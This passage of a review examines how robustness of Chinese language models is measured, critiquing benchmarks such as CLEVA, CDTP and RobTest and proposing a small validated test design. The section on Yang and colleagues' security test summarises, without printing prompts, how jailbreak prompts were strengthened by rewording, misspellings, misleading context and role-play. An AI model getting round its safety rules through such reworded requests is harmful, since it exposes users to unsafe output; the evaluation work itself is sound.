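Other studies report relative drops, which don't show a steady trend with model size either. When Zhao and colleagues added typing errors at the 10% rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest 3.7%, but the three Qwen models lost 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% in order of size. Wang and colleagues found average losses of 5.4%, 6.3% and 5.0% for Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Larger models often lose a smaller share of their accuracy, but a tester can't assume that a particular large model will.

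### Do rankings survive rewording?

Even if rewording lowers every score, a benchmark may still put the models in the right order. Researchers usually measure this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means about three pairs have swapped order, and a τ of 0.87 means about 16 have.

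Lunardi and colleagues found values above 0.9 on all six of their multiple-choice benchmarks, although accuracy generally fell. On MMLU, for instance, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than they typically did on reworded questions. Kostić and colleagues, by contrast, describe rankings as unstable. Their results were:

| Change | MMLU | SQuAD | AMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
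| New sentence structure | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The two studies therefore agree on multiple-choice questions, including the one benchmark they share. The instability appears in tasks that Lunardi and colleagues did not test, where the model has to find or write an answer.

Lunardi and colleagues' methods also made stable rankings more likely. They ranked the models by median accuracy over 1,000 random mixtures of original and rewritten wordings, which smooths out the effect of any one rewrite. Kostić and colleagues used only one rewrite of each kind. Lunardi and colleagues' models also ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, and models that far apart rarely swap ranks.

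The choice of threshold also matters. *Benchmark^2* (2026), which measures how much a ranking changes between random samples of a benchmark's questions, calls an average τ above 0.7 highly stable. Kostić and colleagues require more than 0.8 for moderate agreement and more than 0.9 for strict agreement, applied to the lower end of the confidence interval. All six of their values exceed 0.7, but only the two for MMLU meet their strict standard.

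A high τ across many models is little reassurance to someone choosing between a few leading ones, because even with only three reversed pairs among 23 models, one of those pairs could be the top two. Neither study used Chinese questions, so anyone running a Chinese test would have to report whether the models with the closest scores on it change places.

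## What existing multi-dimensional evaluations of Chinese models cover

Several evaluations of Chinese models are described as comprehensive or multi-dimensional, including the one in which Yang and colleagues claimed that such evaluations were missing. Their dimensions can be areas of security, metrics such as fairness, or qualities such as good style, so an evaluation can have many dimensions and still test only one kind of perturbation, or none.

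### Criteria for comparing them

These seven criteria apply to robustness in the narrower sense, where the input changes and the correct answer does not.

| Criterion | Minimum needed to meet it |
|---|---|
| Separate results | A score for each of at least two kinds of perturbation |
| Chinese-specific changes | At least one change that depends on how Chinese is written, such as homophones, look-alike characters, pinyin or script |
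| Several tasks | At least two kinds of task, such as answering questions and classifying reviews |
| Human validation | People check the changed items as well as the originals |
| Paired scores | Clean and perturbed scores on the same items |
| Public data | Other testers can obtain the items |
| Current models | At least one model from the past year |

An evaluation could meet this low standard by using two kinds of perturbation at a single strength and having people check only a sample of the changed items.

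Human validation is a more important criterion than up-to-date results. If the items are public, anyone can update old results by running a newer model on them, but if no one has checked the items, the newer model would face the same faulty ones.

### Yang and colleagues' security test

Yang and colleagues collected over 12,000 prompts in four areas: values (such as gender bias), robustness, the security of training data, and prompt injection, which uses instructions in the input to make a model misbehave. The areas have 19 subcategories, the largest of which contains 2,972 jailbreaks, or attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules.

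People wrote some of the prompts, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the Chinese model Kimi generated others. At least two experts reviewed each subcategory, and the review removed 20–30% of the samples. One of the review's rules was that prompts should avoid ambiguity. This makes sense for a security test, but it excludes one of the two features of Chinese that Yang and colleagues gave as reasons for more robustness research.

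The test had two phases. In the first, the researchers gave five models about 300 plain prompts from each subcategory and counted how often the output was harmful or otherwise unacceptable. In the second, they took prompts that had not produced such output and made them more elaborate by rewording them, adding misspellings and symbols, surrounding them with irrelevant or misleading background, or putting them into a role-play scenario.

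These four kinds of change could have been the basis of a multi-dimensional robustness test, but Yang and colleagues report results by model and topic, not by kind of change. For example, the second-phase success rate for Qwen2.5-3B was 55.2% on gender and 53.6% on robustness. Readers can't tell from these figures whether rewording, misspelling or role-play was responsible.

The two phases are also hard to compare. The paper defines the success rate of jailbreaks as successes divided by attempts, but the attempts in the second phase could be all the prompts or only those that failed in the first. For MiniCPM-2B, the rate was 63.2% in the first phase and 85.0% in the second. With 300 prompts, for example, about 190 would have succeeded in the first phase and 110 would have failed. If the 85% refers to those 110, the changes made about 94 more prompts succeed. If it refers to all 300, they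 made only about 65 more succeed.

It is also unclear whether all five models were tested on the second-phase prompts. According to the procedure, they were, but each worked example covers only the three models that had resisted in the first phase.

Testers normally calculate an attack success rate using only items that the model first handled correctly, as Liu, Cai and Qi also did with their shopping reviews. But this creates a problem if the model's answers vary between attempts. Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer to any prompt 30% of the time, at random. In the first phase, 90 of 300 prompts would succeed. About 63 of the other 210 would succeed if the tester simply repeated them, so a tester who had modified them might credit those successes to changes that had no effect. Rerunning some of the remaining prompts unchanged would reveal this, but Yang and colleagues describe no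 such control.

Some of the changes may not be valid perturbations either. A role-play scenario can give a request a legitimate purpose that the original lacked, so a person might reasonably answer the two differently. The experts reviewed the original prompts, but the paper mentions no review of the changed ones.

The paper's definition of a successful attack is another problem. Four of the five conditions that count as success concern biased, leaked, malicious or otherwise harmful content. The other covers answers that are "illogical, inconsistent, or harmful" after a change to the input. A contradictory answer about a train timetable would therefore count as much as dangerous advice in the robustness figure. The paper doesn't say whether people or a program judged the answers.

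Nothing in the test is specific to written Chinese. Yang and colleagues describe no changes that use homophones, pinyin or word boundaries. Their examples of format changes are misspellings and substituted symbols, which work in any language. They say their approach exposes more weaknesses than existing methods, but report no experiment with another method.

On security, the commercial model Qwen-plus resisted the attacks better than the small open models. But in one second-phase case about gender bias, it gave a biased answer, as did the two other models that had resisted in the first phase. This is a reason to test a model with more than one wording of a request, though it doesn't show how often the model would get an ordinary question wrong after a typing error.

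### CLEVA's combined changes

*CLEVA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a platform from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Shanghai AI Laboratory, had already provided a much broader evaluation. It tests models on 31 tasks in Chinese. Twenty measure abilities such as reasoning and cultural knowledge, and the other 11 are practical tasks such as translation and summarising. The platform has about 370,000 test items, about a third of them new, from 84 datasets.

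CLEVA follows HELM, Stanford University's evaluation of English models, in measuring robustness alongside accuracy, fairness and other qualities. To test robustness, it makes three kinds of random change to the same text:

- it replaces words with synonyms, with a probability of 30%;
- it replaces words with others that have the same pinyin without tones, with a probability of 5%;
- it swaps characters, with a probability of 5%.

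The second change is specific to Chinese, but synonym replacements are much more common. The sentence 我明天坐火车去北京 ("I'm taking the train to Beijing tomorrow") has six words. If each word has these chances of being replaced, an altered version will contain on average 1.8 synonyms and 0.3 homophones, and about 74% of altered versions will have no homophone at all. Because CLEVA gives a single robustness score for the mixture, a model could be very sensitive to homophones without the score reflecting it.

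The changes can also alter an item's meaning, since CLEVA's rules allow swaps such as 买 ("buy") for 卖 ("sell"). Li and colleagues describe carefully training and checking the people who wrote new items, but they don't mention any human check of the altered ones. Some original items may also contain errors. In the paper's example of writing a sentence in pinyin, the answer key gives 的 as dí and 当 as dàng, although the correct readings in that sentence are de and dāng.

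The robustness score is the worst-case accuracy across the altered versions of each item. Li and colleagues don't say how many versions there are, but their totals are consistent with one per item. They wrote an average of 3.95 prompt templates for each dataset, so 370,000 items would produce about 1.46 million queries. The full set has over 9 million, about six times as many, which would fit one original, one version altered for robustness and four altered for fairness. If so, the "worst case" comes from a single random alteration, and a different alteration could change the result.

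CLEVA's fairness test also converts simplified characters to traditional ones, turns Mandarin into Cantonese by rule, and replaces personal names and gendered words. Although CLEVA classes it under fairness, changing the script is a format perturbation. Most models ranked differently on fairness than on accuracy, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because many models had rarely seen traditional characters in training. But the fairness score combines all four changes, so it can't confirm this explanation. When Zheng and colleagues converted only the script of RegioZH's questions and tested newer models, the overall effect was small.

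The main results are also difficult to interpret because they are win rates. A model's win rate is the probability that it beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task. If every model lost half its accuracy after the changes, the win rates could stay the same. Li and colleagues do report that scores were generally lower on the altered texts, and that text classification and opinion mining were among the more sensitive tasks.

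The paper is unclear about how many of its 23 models were tested for robustness. According to a chart caption, cost limited the test to ChatGPT and Claude-instant, but the text also comments on LLaMA's robustness. The caption probably means that these two were the only commercial models tested. If so, GPT-4, the most accurate model overall, has no robustness score.

CLEVA is strongest on prompt templates, the only kind of change for which it gives a separate result. For each dataset, it can report the average, best and worst scores and the standard deviation across several wordings of the instruction. Scores varied less between templates for models trained to follow instructions than for other models. They varied more for small models, such as ChatGLM2-6B and Baichuan-7B, than for large ones.

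Li and colleagues planned to add new data continuously and to hold frequent rounds of testing, but the public record suggests that this didn't last. A September 2025 copy of the project's GitHub page, CUHK LaVi Lab's *CLEVA* (2023), shows only seven recorded updates. Its latest news item was from November 2023, and it offered only the first version of the data. The group may have continued testing models privately, but other testers had no newer data to use.

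CLEVA is still usable because HELM's developers added its items, templates and perturbations to their own software in 2023. A tester can apply its robustness perturbations, its fairness perturbations or both to a current model. When CUHK LaVi Lab compared HELM's results for ChatGPT with CLEVA's on four tasks, they differed by at most 1.3 points. CLEVA's licence forbids sharing modified versions, so a tester who corrected its invalid items would need permission to publish the improved set.

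### What CDTP calls robustness

*CDTP* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) presents a Chinese benchmark that includes robustness as one of its three main parts. It uses more than seven million short texts from online encyclopedias, each paired with facts written in three parts, called triples. The triple for France's capital would be (法国, 首都, 巴黎), or "France, capital, Paris".

In the benchmark's three tasks, the model fills in the missing part of a triple, answers a question about a triple, or writes a sentence that expresses one or more triples. The first two tasks offer ten options each. For the main experiments, Wu and colleagues used eight models, none with more than about nine billion parameters, and a sample of 10,000 texts.

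The CDTP robustness experiment tested one model, Yi-9B, on three other datasets before and after training it on CDTP, to see whether the training helped with unfamiliar material. Yi-9B improved on all three. Researchers often call this robustness to out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the training data. That is a legitimate use of the word, but the experiment used different questions instead of perturbing the same ones, so a low score could simply mean that the new questions are harder.

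The three datasets, YAGO3-10, HotpotQA and WebNLG, were originally in English, and the description of the experiment includes no translation step. The robustness results of this Chinese benchmark therefore seem to come from English text.

Wu and colleagues cite ambiguity as a reason for building the benchmark. Their example, 武汉市长江大桥, normally means "the Yangtze River Bridge in Wuhan", but with the word boundary after 长 instead of before it, it could mean "Jiang Daqiao, the mayor of Wuhan". To test such difficulties, they chose some wrong options that match other senses of a word in the question. But they give no separate score for those questions, and the printed examples depend on knowledge. One is a question about a date of birth, with the ten years from 1680 to 1689 as options.

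CDTP includes two tasks, triple completion and question answering, that can ask for the same fact in different formats, such as (法国, 首都, ?) and 法国的首都是什么? ("What is the capital of France?"). On history and politics, the models' accuracy differed considerably between the two tasks, against a guessing baseline of 10%. This is the closest CDTP comes to a perturbation result, though it isn't labelled as one.

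| Model | Triple | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-9B | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 40.1% | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 37.1% | 20.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 34.5% | 18.7% |
| Phi-2 | 19.1% | 19.7% |

Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, also did better with triples, at 56.5% against 42.6%. (The paper's table swaps the labels of this model and Qwen1.5-7B, as a comparison with the main results shows.) Training on CDTP reduced Yi-9B's gap only slightly, from 15.6 to 13.6 points.

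Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of Chinese, including words with several meanings and ambiguous grammar. They didn't run the same comparison in English, so their experiments can't establish this. A question such as "What is the molecular formula of this compound?" also isn't ambiguous in Chinese. The two tasks may use different facts, since the paper doesn't say that each triple appears in both. Asking about the same triples in both formats would make the gap a proper measure of sensitivity to format.

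### A proposed framework for language quality

Zhong and Li (2026), in *A Standardized Framework for Evaluating Language Quality of Chinese Large Language Models*, propose a common evaluation procedure rather than another benchmark. They argue that existing Chinese tests measure knowledge and reasoning more than the quality of the language a model produces. They describe their framework as a step towards a formal standard, and its recommendations are not binding unless stated otherwise.

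The framework has eight dimensions of quality, such as linguistic correctness, style and factual grounding. The seventh is robustness and stability, which covers:

- sensitivity to the prompt;
- consistency when the question is reworded;
- variation between repeated runs;
- stability under different decoding settings, which control how the model selects its next token.

Zhong and Li would have testers change the prompts, repeat the runs and report how stable the results were. They also advise against reducing everything to one overall score, and want any such score to appear with the results behind it. An evaluation that followed this advice would avoid the main weakness of CLEVA's robustness score. Zhong and Li write that evaluations often try each prompt only once, which hides sensitivity to wording and random variation. This criticism partly agrees with that of Yang and colleagues.

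The framework doesn't specify which Chinese perturbations a test should include. Its Chinese-specific checks mostly concern output, such as whether a model uses the right punctuation, mixes simplified and traditional characters, or writes an official notice too casually. These checks are useful, but a model could pass them and still misunderstand a question with a homophone error.

The framework's treatment of ambiguity could also produce conflicting scores. It lists "resistance to ambiguity" as an indicator of robustness, but puts asking for clarification under interaction quality. A model that always reads 鸡不吃了 as "the chicken has stopped eating" might score well for stability and badly for failing to ask what the speaker meant. Testers would have to separate ambiguous questions from those with one meaning before scoring either group.

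A framework of this kind can make results easier to compare, but it doesn't supply the test. Likewise, a national standard that listed robustness as an indicator could specify what testers should report, but somebody would still have to write the changed items and have native readers check them.

### How far the claim holds

Tests with many Chinese-specific changes have begun to appear, but *CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and ChiSafe-PAS (2026) measure safety, not general task performance.

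The table compares nine evaluations, including several that test only part of the problem. It omits whether each evaluation's data is public, since developers can release or withdraw data at any time.

| Evaluation | Kinds of change | Specific to written Chinese | Tasks | Human check of changed items | Clean and changed scores on the same items | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
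| *Expanding Scope* (2023) | Four, scored separately and combined | Homophones, look-alikes | Reviews and news topics | Ratings of a sample | Yes | RoBERTa (2019) |
| CLEVA, by Li and colleagues (2023) | Templates scored separately, most others combined | Same-pinyin words, script | 31 | None described | Yes, mainly as rankings | Models available in July 2023 |
| HellaSwag-Pro (2025) | Seven, scored separately, but only one is a simple rewording | None | Everyday situations | Yes | Yes | Models from 2024 |
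| Yang and colleagues (2025) | Four, not scored separately | None described | Security prompts | None described | No | Qwen2.5-3B (2024) |
| AntIF (2025) | Four kinds of distraction, scored separately | None, items in English | Arithmetic and knowledge questions | None described | Yes | Qwen2.5-7B (2024) |
| CDTP, by Wu and colleagues (2025) | None | None | Three, about encyclopedia facts | Not applicable | No | Qwen3-32B (2025) |
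| TokSuite, Chinese part (2025) | 18, scored separately | Pinyin, script and others | Very easy questions | Native speakers wrote the changes | Yes | 14 small models of its own |
| CHA-Gen (2026) | None | Ambiguous sentences | Detection, comparison, translation | Not applicable | Not applicable | Qwen3 (2025) |
| CSSBench, by Zhou and colleagues (2026) | Four | Yes | Safety questions | Manual filtering of harmless items | Data include both versions | Models from 2025 |

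In 2023, *Expanding Scope* compared four kinds of change on two tasks, and CLEVA applied a mixture of changes to a far wider range of tasks. The claim that existing work looked mostly at isolated perturbations was therefore already too strong in April 2025. Yang and colleagues cite neither paper, and their own evaluation does less than either to separate the effects of different changes.

The claim that comprehensive evaluation was lacking is much better supported. TokSuite has the widest range of separate Chinese changes in the table, but its questions are very easy and its models are small. CLEVA has the widest range of tasks, but it combines most of its changes and does not describe any human check of them. *Expanding Scope* appears to come closest to meeting the criteria, but it tested small classification models from before 2020, and many of its altered texts may not be valid.

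None of the nine evaluations in the table tests a current general-purpose model on several ordinary tasks and gives separate results for several human-checked, Chinese-specific changes. None tested a model released in 2026. It is safer to call such evaluations rare than non-existent, because the table is not a complete survey and companies may have better unpublished tests.

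## Why comprehensive Chinese benchmarks are rare, and how to design one

None of the researchers discussed so far investigated why comprehensive Chinese benchmarks are rare. There is evidence that most of the obstacles in this table exist, but the claim that any of them caused the shortage is an inference.

| Possible cause | Evidence that the obstacle exists | Specific to Chinese? |
|---|---|---|
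| Cost of having people check items | Documented | No |
| No agreed list of dimensions | Documented | No |
| English tools that assume spaces between words | Documented | Shared with a few other languages |
| Research split between ambiguity, spelling, reasoning and safety | Inferred from what existing studies cover | Unknown |
| Test data leaking into training | Documented, including for Chinese | No |
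| Benchmarks ageing quickly | Documented | No |

Checking altered items takes a lot of work, partly because so many of them fail. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (2023), Chen, Gao and colleagues had annotators check English texts produced by three common attack methods. Only 20% to 31.5% were valid, depending on the method, so a tester would have to check three to five texts for each usable one. Chinese studies have generally checked small samples. Liu, Cai and Qi had volunteers rate 30 texts per method, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers* (2020) reports checking 50 altered sentences.

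Researchers also disagree about what to include. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, divide the field into deliberate manipulation and unfamiliar data, while *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) uses character, word and sentence changes at three strengths each. Tests with the same label can also differ. *Calling the Bluff* (2026), on detecting harmful chat messages, reports that replacing half the content words with pinyin lowered the detector's score by only 0.2%. Altıntaş and colleagues found a far larger loss when they converted whole questions to toneless pinyin. The tasks and models were different too, so these results don't show how much of the gap comes from the amount of pinyin.

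The lack of spaces in Chinese is an obstacle, but not a large one today. *perturber* includes an English change that capitalises words and another that joins them, turning "hello world" into "HelloWorld". Neither affects ordinary Chinese text, which has no capital letters or spaces, but Chinese researchers have had substitutes for years. *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces* (2020) compares replacing characters, words and sentence-pieces, which are chunks that a program learns from text. Human judges rated the sentence-piece versions the most fluent on all four datasets.

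Recent work shows the split between research areas. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), for instance, covers only visual changes to characters, and only in content moderation. The split may be as much an effect of the shortage of comprehensive benchmarks as a cause, since researchers who lack the resources for a broad test will naturally specialise.

Leakage affects Chinese benchmarks. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) ranks models by signs that they saw test questions in training, and the five highest-risk models on C-Eval, a well-known Chinese exam benchmark, were all Qwen models. Leakage can distort a robustness score in either direction. If the original questions leaked, the test can exaggerate the drop in score from rewording, as may have happened with the M3KE exam questions. If the changed versions leaked, the model looks more robust than it is. *An Open Source Data Contamination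 Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that leaked questions do not raise scores uniformly, which makes the effect hard to correct for.

Finally, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, argue that new models appear too quickly for it to be practical to keep repeating large evaluations with fixed data. But a benchmark's ageing is less of a problem for testing robustness than for testing knowledge. Once models answer nearly all the original questions correctly, those questions no longer show which models know more, but they are well suited to testing robustness. On two widely used English benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, *Brittlebench* attributes more than half of the variation in whether a model answered correctly to changes in the input. This estimate is an upper limit because it includes random variation between runs.

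Most of these obstacles affect English too, but English has broader tests, most likely because researchers working on English had more to build on. Wang and colleagues assembled AdvGLUE largely from existing attack methods and an existing benchmark, and Brittlebench runs on widely used evaluation software. A Chinese team has to adapt or write more of the changes itself before it can start paying readers.

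### What it costs to check every item

Suppose a benchmark has six kinds of perturbation, three strengths and five tasks. That makes 90 combinations, and 300 items for each makes 27,000 changed items. If two people each spend a minute on every item, checking takes 900 hours, which is more than five months of full-time work for one person.

The tester also needs many readers, because no reader should see more than one version of a question. Each question has 19 versions, the original and 18 changed ones, so two readers per version makes 38 readers. Each would read 1,500 items, for 950 hours in total. Using five readers per item, as recommended earlier, would take 95 people and 2,375 hours.

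There are three obvious ways to save time on the 900 hours:

| Approach | Items people read | Hours | Error it brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 27,000 | 900 | Two readers may make the same mistake |
| Check 50 items per cell | 4,500 | 150 | Most invalid items stay in the test |
| Drop implausible cells | 20,100 | 670 | Nobody sees failures in the dropped cells |
| Let a model read first | 5,590 | 186 | The model may miss what the tested models miss |

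If five of the 50 items checked in a cell are invalid, the estimated invalid share is 10%, but the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. Pooling cells narrows this range but doesn't remove the invalid items. If 10% of the 22,500 unchecked items are invalid, 2,250 remain in the benchmark.

Dropping cells leaves 67, assuming that two of the six changes, script and option order, need only one strength, and that only two of the five tasks have answer options. This loses little, because the dropped cells make no sense. Dropping a cell because its items look too hard is riskier, since models may fail on those items.

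For the third saving, suppose 10% of the items are invalid, and a model flags 80% of the invalid items and 10% of the valid ones. People would check the 4,590 flagged items and a random 1,000 of the rest. The model would miss 540 invalid items, about 2.4% of the items it did not flag.

Those error rates are only assumptions, and the errors may not be random. A model that barely distinguishes tones might accept the same bad homophone swaps that confuse the models under test. When *perturber* was tested with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge of meaning, the judge accepted on average 67% of changes intended to keep the meaning and 15% of those intended to alter it. It also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is unlikely to have the same answer. For Chinese, testers should measure the first reader's mistakes separately for each kind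 of change. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), on Tibetan, likewise uses automatic screening to reduce the work but leaves the final decision to people.

### RobTest as a model of design

Chen and colleagues built RobTest, a program that tests English classifiers on eight dimensions of robustness and reports each separately. The examples below all alter the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy."

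| Dimension | English example | Use in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "swet adn" | Needs new errors based on pinyin input, such as 坐 → 做 |
| Look-alikes | "romaňtîĉ" | Works, but the new character may form another word |
| Sound-alikes | "wotch" | Works with homophones, with the same risk |
| Synonyms | "playful" → "naughty" | Works after word segmentation |
| Words predicted from context | "comedy" → "teleplay" | Works if the model can predict words of several characters |
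| Word endings | "watch" → "watched" | No close equivalent |
| Sentence structure | "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy" | Needs Chinese patterns, such as 我吃了苹果 → 我把苹果吃了 ("I ate the apple") |
| Distraction | Adding "True is not False" | Works directly |

A Chinese version would also need changes that RobTest lacks, such as switching between simplified and traditional characters.

RobTest tests each dimension at several strengths. For most malicious character changes, strength is the number of edits divided by the number of characters. For word changes and ordinary users' typing errors, it is the share of words altered. For sentence changes, it is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original and the new sentence. Because these scales differ, a strength of 10% on one is not equivalent to 10% on another.

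The character scale works poorly for short Chinese questions. In the six-character question stem about France, a single edit changes about 17% of the characters, which exceeds RobTest's two weakest levels, 5% and 10%. Setting the perturbation strength by how many readers can still recover the meaning avoids this problem.

Chen and colleagues made at least 100 altered versions of every text at each strength of alteration, then calculated average and worst-case accuracy. RoBERTa-base classified 95.3% of unaltered film-review sentences correctly. With malicious typing errors in 5% of the characters, its average accuracy was still 90.1%, but its worst-case accuracy was only 35.5%. The average is roughly what an ordinary user would see, while the worst case would matter to somebody who could keep trying. This part of the protocol works equally well in Chinese.

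RobTest can choose which words to edit at random or by ranking them by importance. Ranking lowered the average score further than random edits did, to 71.7%, but its worst-case score was higher, at 66.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that ranking restricts the search to certain words and so misses some failures that random edits find. Random edits are also simpler for a chat model that provides no confidence scores.

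To combine the strengths, RobTest starts with the score θ₁ at the strongest level and works down to the weakest:

V₁ = θ₁, and then Vₜ = β × Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × θₜ

With β = 0.5, the weakest level contributes half the final score and the next weakest a quarter. In Chen and colleagues' formula, a smaller β gives less weight to strong changes, although they write that it gives more. A tester who followed their advice for a high-risk use would therefore reduce the weight of strong changes when they meant to increase it. Publishing the score at each level avoids this problem.

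The idea behind the weighting is that weaker changes are more often valid. Three annotators tested this on 50 successful alterations of each kind at each strength, with these shares judged valid:

| Strength | Malicious typing errors | Malicious sound-alikes | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 100% | 44% | Not tested |
| 10% | 94% | 100% | 32% | 28% |
| 30% | 26% | 100% | 20% | 6% |
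| 50% | 6% | 100% | 14% | 2% |

Limiting the strength works well for typing errors but not for synonyms, more than half of which were invalid even at the weakest level. The perfect result for sound-alikes will not carry over to Chinese, because swaps such as 权利 → 权力 produce real words, whereas the English "wotch" is obviously a misspelling. A Chinese RobTest would therefore still need people to check its items.

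### When changes combine

People make several kinds of mistake in the same message, but most tests apply one change at a time. Suppose a model gets these results on a Chinese test (the numbers are invented):

| | Simplified characters | Traditional characters |
|---|---|---|
| No typing error | 90% | 88% |
| Homophone error | 86% | 70% |

Traditional characters alone lower the score by 2 points, and the homophone error alone lowers it by 4. If these effects simply added up, the model would score 84% with both changes, but it scores 70%. Testing each change separately would have missed most of this drop. The model might recover from a wrong character when the surrounding text is familiar, but fail when that text is in a less familiar script.

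Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, measured this kind of effect in English. They rewrote questions in the style of learners with eight different first languages, added typing errors at three rates, and tested four models on the original, each change alone, and both together. Their measure is

interaction = (loss from the first change + loss from the second) − loss from both

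In the invented example, the interaction is 6 − 20 = −14 points, so the combined loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses. Liu, Yang and colleagues found the reverse on MMLU. LLaMA-3-8B scored 69.2% on the original questions, 49.2% with Mandarin-style learner English, 50.1% with the most typing errors and 42.8% with both. The separate losses add up to 39.1 points, but the combined loss was only 26.4, so the interaction is +12.7. The combined loss was smaller partly because scores can't fall much below chance.

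For ChatGPT-5.2, the paper's text reports an average interaction of about 11 points on MMLU, but the accuracies in its chart give only about half a point at the highest typo rate. In multi-turn conversations, where a model judged the quality of the answers, the combined effect was worse than the sum of the separate effects for ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 but better for Qwen2.5-7B. So the separate effects don't reliably predict the combined one. Some of the loss may also come from invalid items, because rewriting academic questions at a beginner's level could remove a term the answer depends on.

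Brittlebench also applied pairs of changes to English questions from MMLU. Some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the order of the changes mattered. The *perturber* example shows how order can matter. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining them gives "HelloWorld", while joining them first gives "Helloworld".

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* reports that four kinds of typing error each reduced performance by at most 40% on their own, but together almost entirely prevented models from understanding the text. Combining them also increased the number of errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing them. Liu, Cai and Qi's combined attack doesn't isolate it either, because it tries the methods one at a time on each word. None of these studies measured an interaction in Chinese with all four matched versions.

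Two changes that are each valid alone can also make an item invalid when combined. In 我想买车,预算十万 ("I want to buy a car, budget 100,000"), replacing 买 ("buy") with toneless "mai" is harmless because 预算 ("budget") implies buying. Replacing 预算 with 大概 ("about") is harmless as long as 买 remains. With both changes, 我想mai车,大概十万 could mean that the writer wants to buy a car or sell one. People therefore have to check the combination, even if they have already accepted each change separately.

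### A minimal design

A useful first benchmark could be much smaller than 27,000 items. It might have three tasks (questions about a short passage, classification of reviews, and exam questions) with 200 original questions each. Each question would appear in ten versions. Here they are for a passage that answers the question "How will the writer travel?":

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | 我明天坐火车去北京 ("I'm taking the train to Beijing tomorrow") |
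| One homophone error | 我明天做火车去北京 |
| Two homophone errors | 我名天做火车去北京 |
| Look-alike character | 我明夭坐火车去北京 |
| Rewording | 明天我要坐火车前往北京 |
| Traditional script | 我明天坐火車去北京 |
| Spacing or punctuation | 我明天 坐火车去北京 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 我明天坐火车去北京。我喜欢喝茶。 ("... I like drinking tea.") |
| One homophone error and rewording | 明天我要做火车前往北京 |
| Edit that changes the answer | 我明天坐飞机去北京 ("... the plane ...") |

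The first eight changes should leave the answer as "by train". The last change detects models that ignore small edits, and it needs a separate score with its own answer key. Measuring how the single homophone error and the rewording interact requires results for the original, each change alone, and the two combined.

**Validation.** The 600 questions make 6,000 versions. Fifty native readers could each read one version of every question, giving each version five readers. At a minute per version, the stricter check recommended earlier would take each reader ten hours, or 500 hours in total. If a quarter of the versions fail, checking their replacements with new readers adds 125 hours.

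If 15% of answers change between right and wrong, the margin of error on an accuracy drop is about 3 points across all 600 questions and 5 points for a single task. This is precise enough to detect large weaknesses but not to rank nearly equal models. Testers should calculate the margin by resampling whole questions with all their versions, because the ten versions of a question are not independent. SinoGlyphBench resampled both items and models, and resampling models gave the wider margin.

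**Ambiguous items.** A separate set could contain 200 ambiguous sentences and 200 similar ones with a single reading, with equal numbers of each for every grammatical structure. Items that readers rejected from the main test because "more than one answer is possible" are good candidates for the ambiguous half. Five readers would need about 33 hours to check the set. Its score should never be included in the robustness average.

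**Renewal.** The tester could publish half the questions for others to inspect and keep the other half private. Replacing 200 questions a year would take about 167 hours of checking. The replacements must be new questions, because *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases and translations of test items as leakage. *TRUCE* (2024) warns that even private questions can leak when testers send them to a company whose terms allow it to train on user data. Testing the same models on the old and new questions would show whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the questions.

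**Signs of a faulty test.** Some results should make the tester distrust the benchmark before drawing conclusions about any model:

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| New readers score much lower on the changed items than on the originals | Too many changed items are invalid or unreadable |
| Repeating the originals changes as many answers as the perturbations do | Random variation is hiding the effect |
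| A model known to be fragile loses nothing | The changes are too weak |
| A model scores well when it sees only the answer options | The options give the answer away |
| Two homophone errors do clearly less harm than one | The strengths are wrong, or the scoring has a mistake |
| Models do far better on public questions than on private ones that readers find equally easy | The public questions have probably leaked |

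The 2020 study of Chinese BERT classifiers offers a rough comparison for the first check. Ten native readers did only 4% worse on altered sentences than on clean ones, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 82% to zero. The readers chose between just two labels, so a check with more options would be harder.

The fragile-model check follows an idea from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), that testers should show an attack is strong enough to find weaknesses before they trust a good score. The Chinese BERT classifier that Liu, Cai and Qi attacked would suit the review task. If the homophone errors don't lower its accuracy, a current model's perfect score on the same items is very little evidence of robustness.
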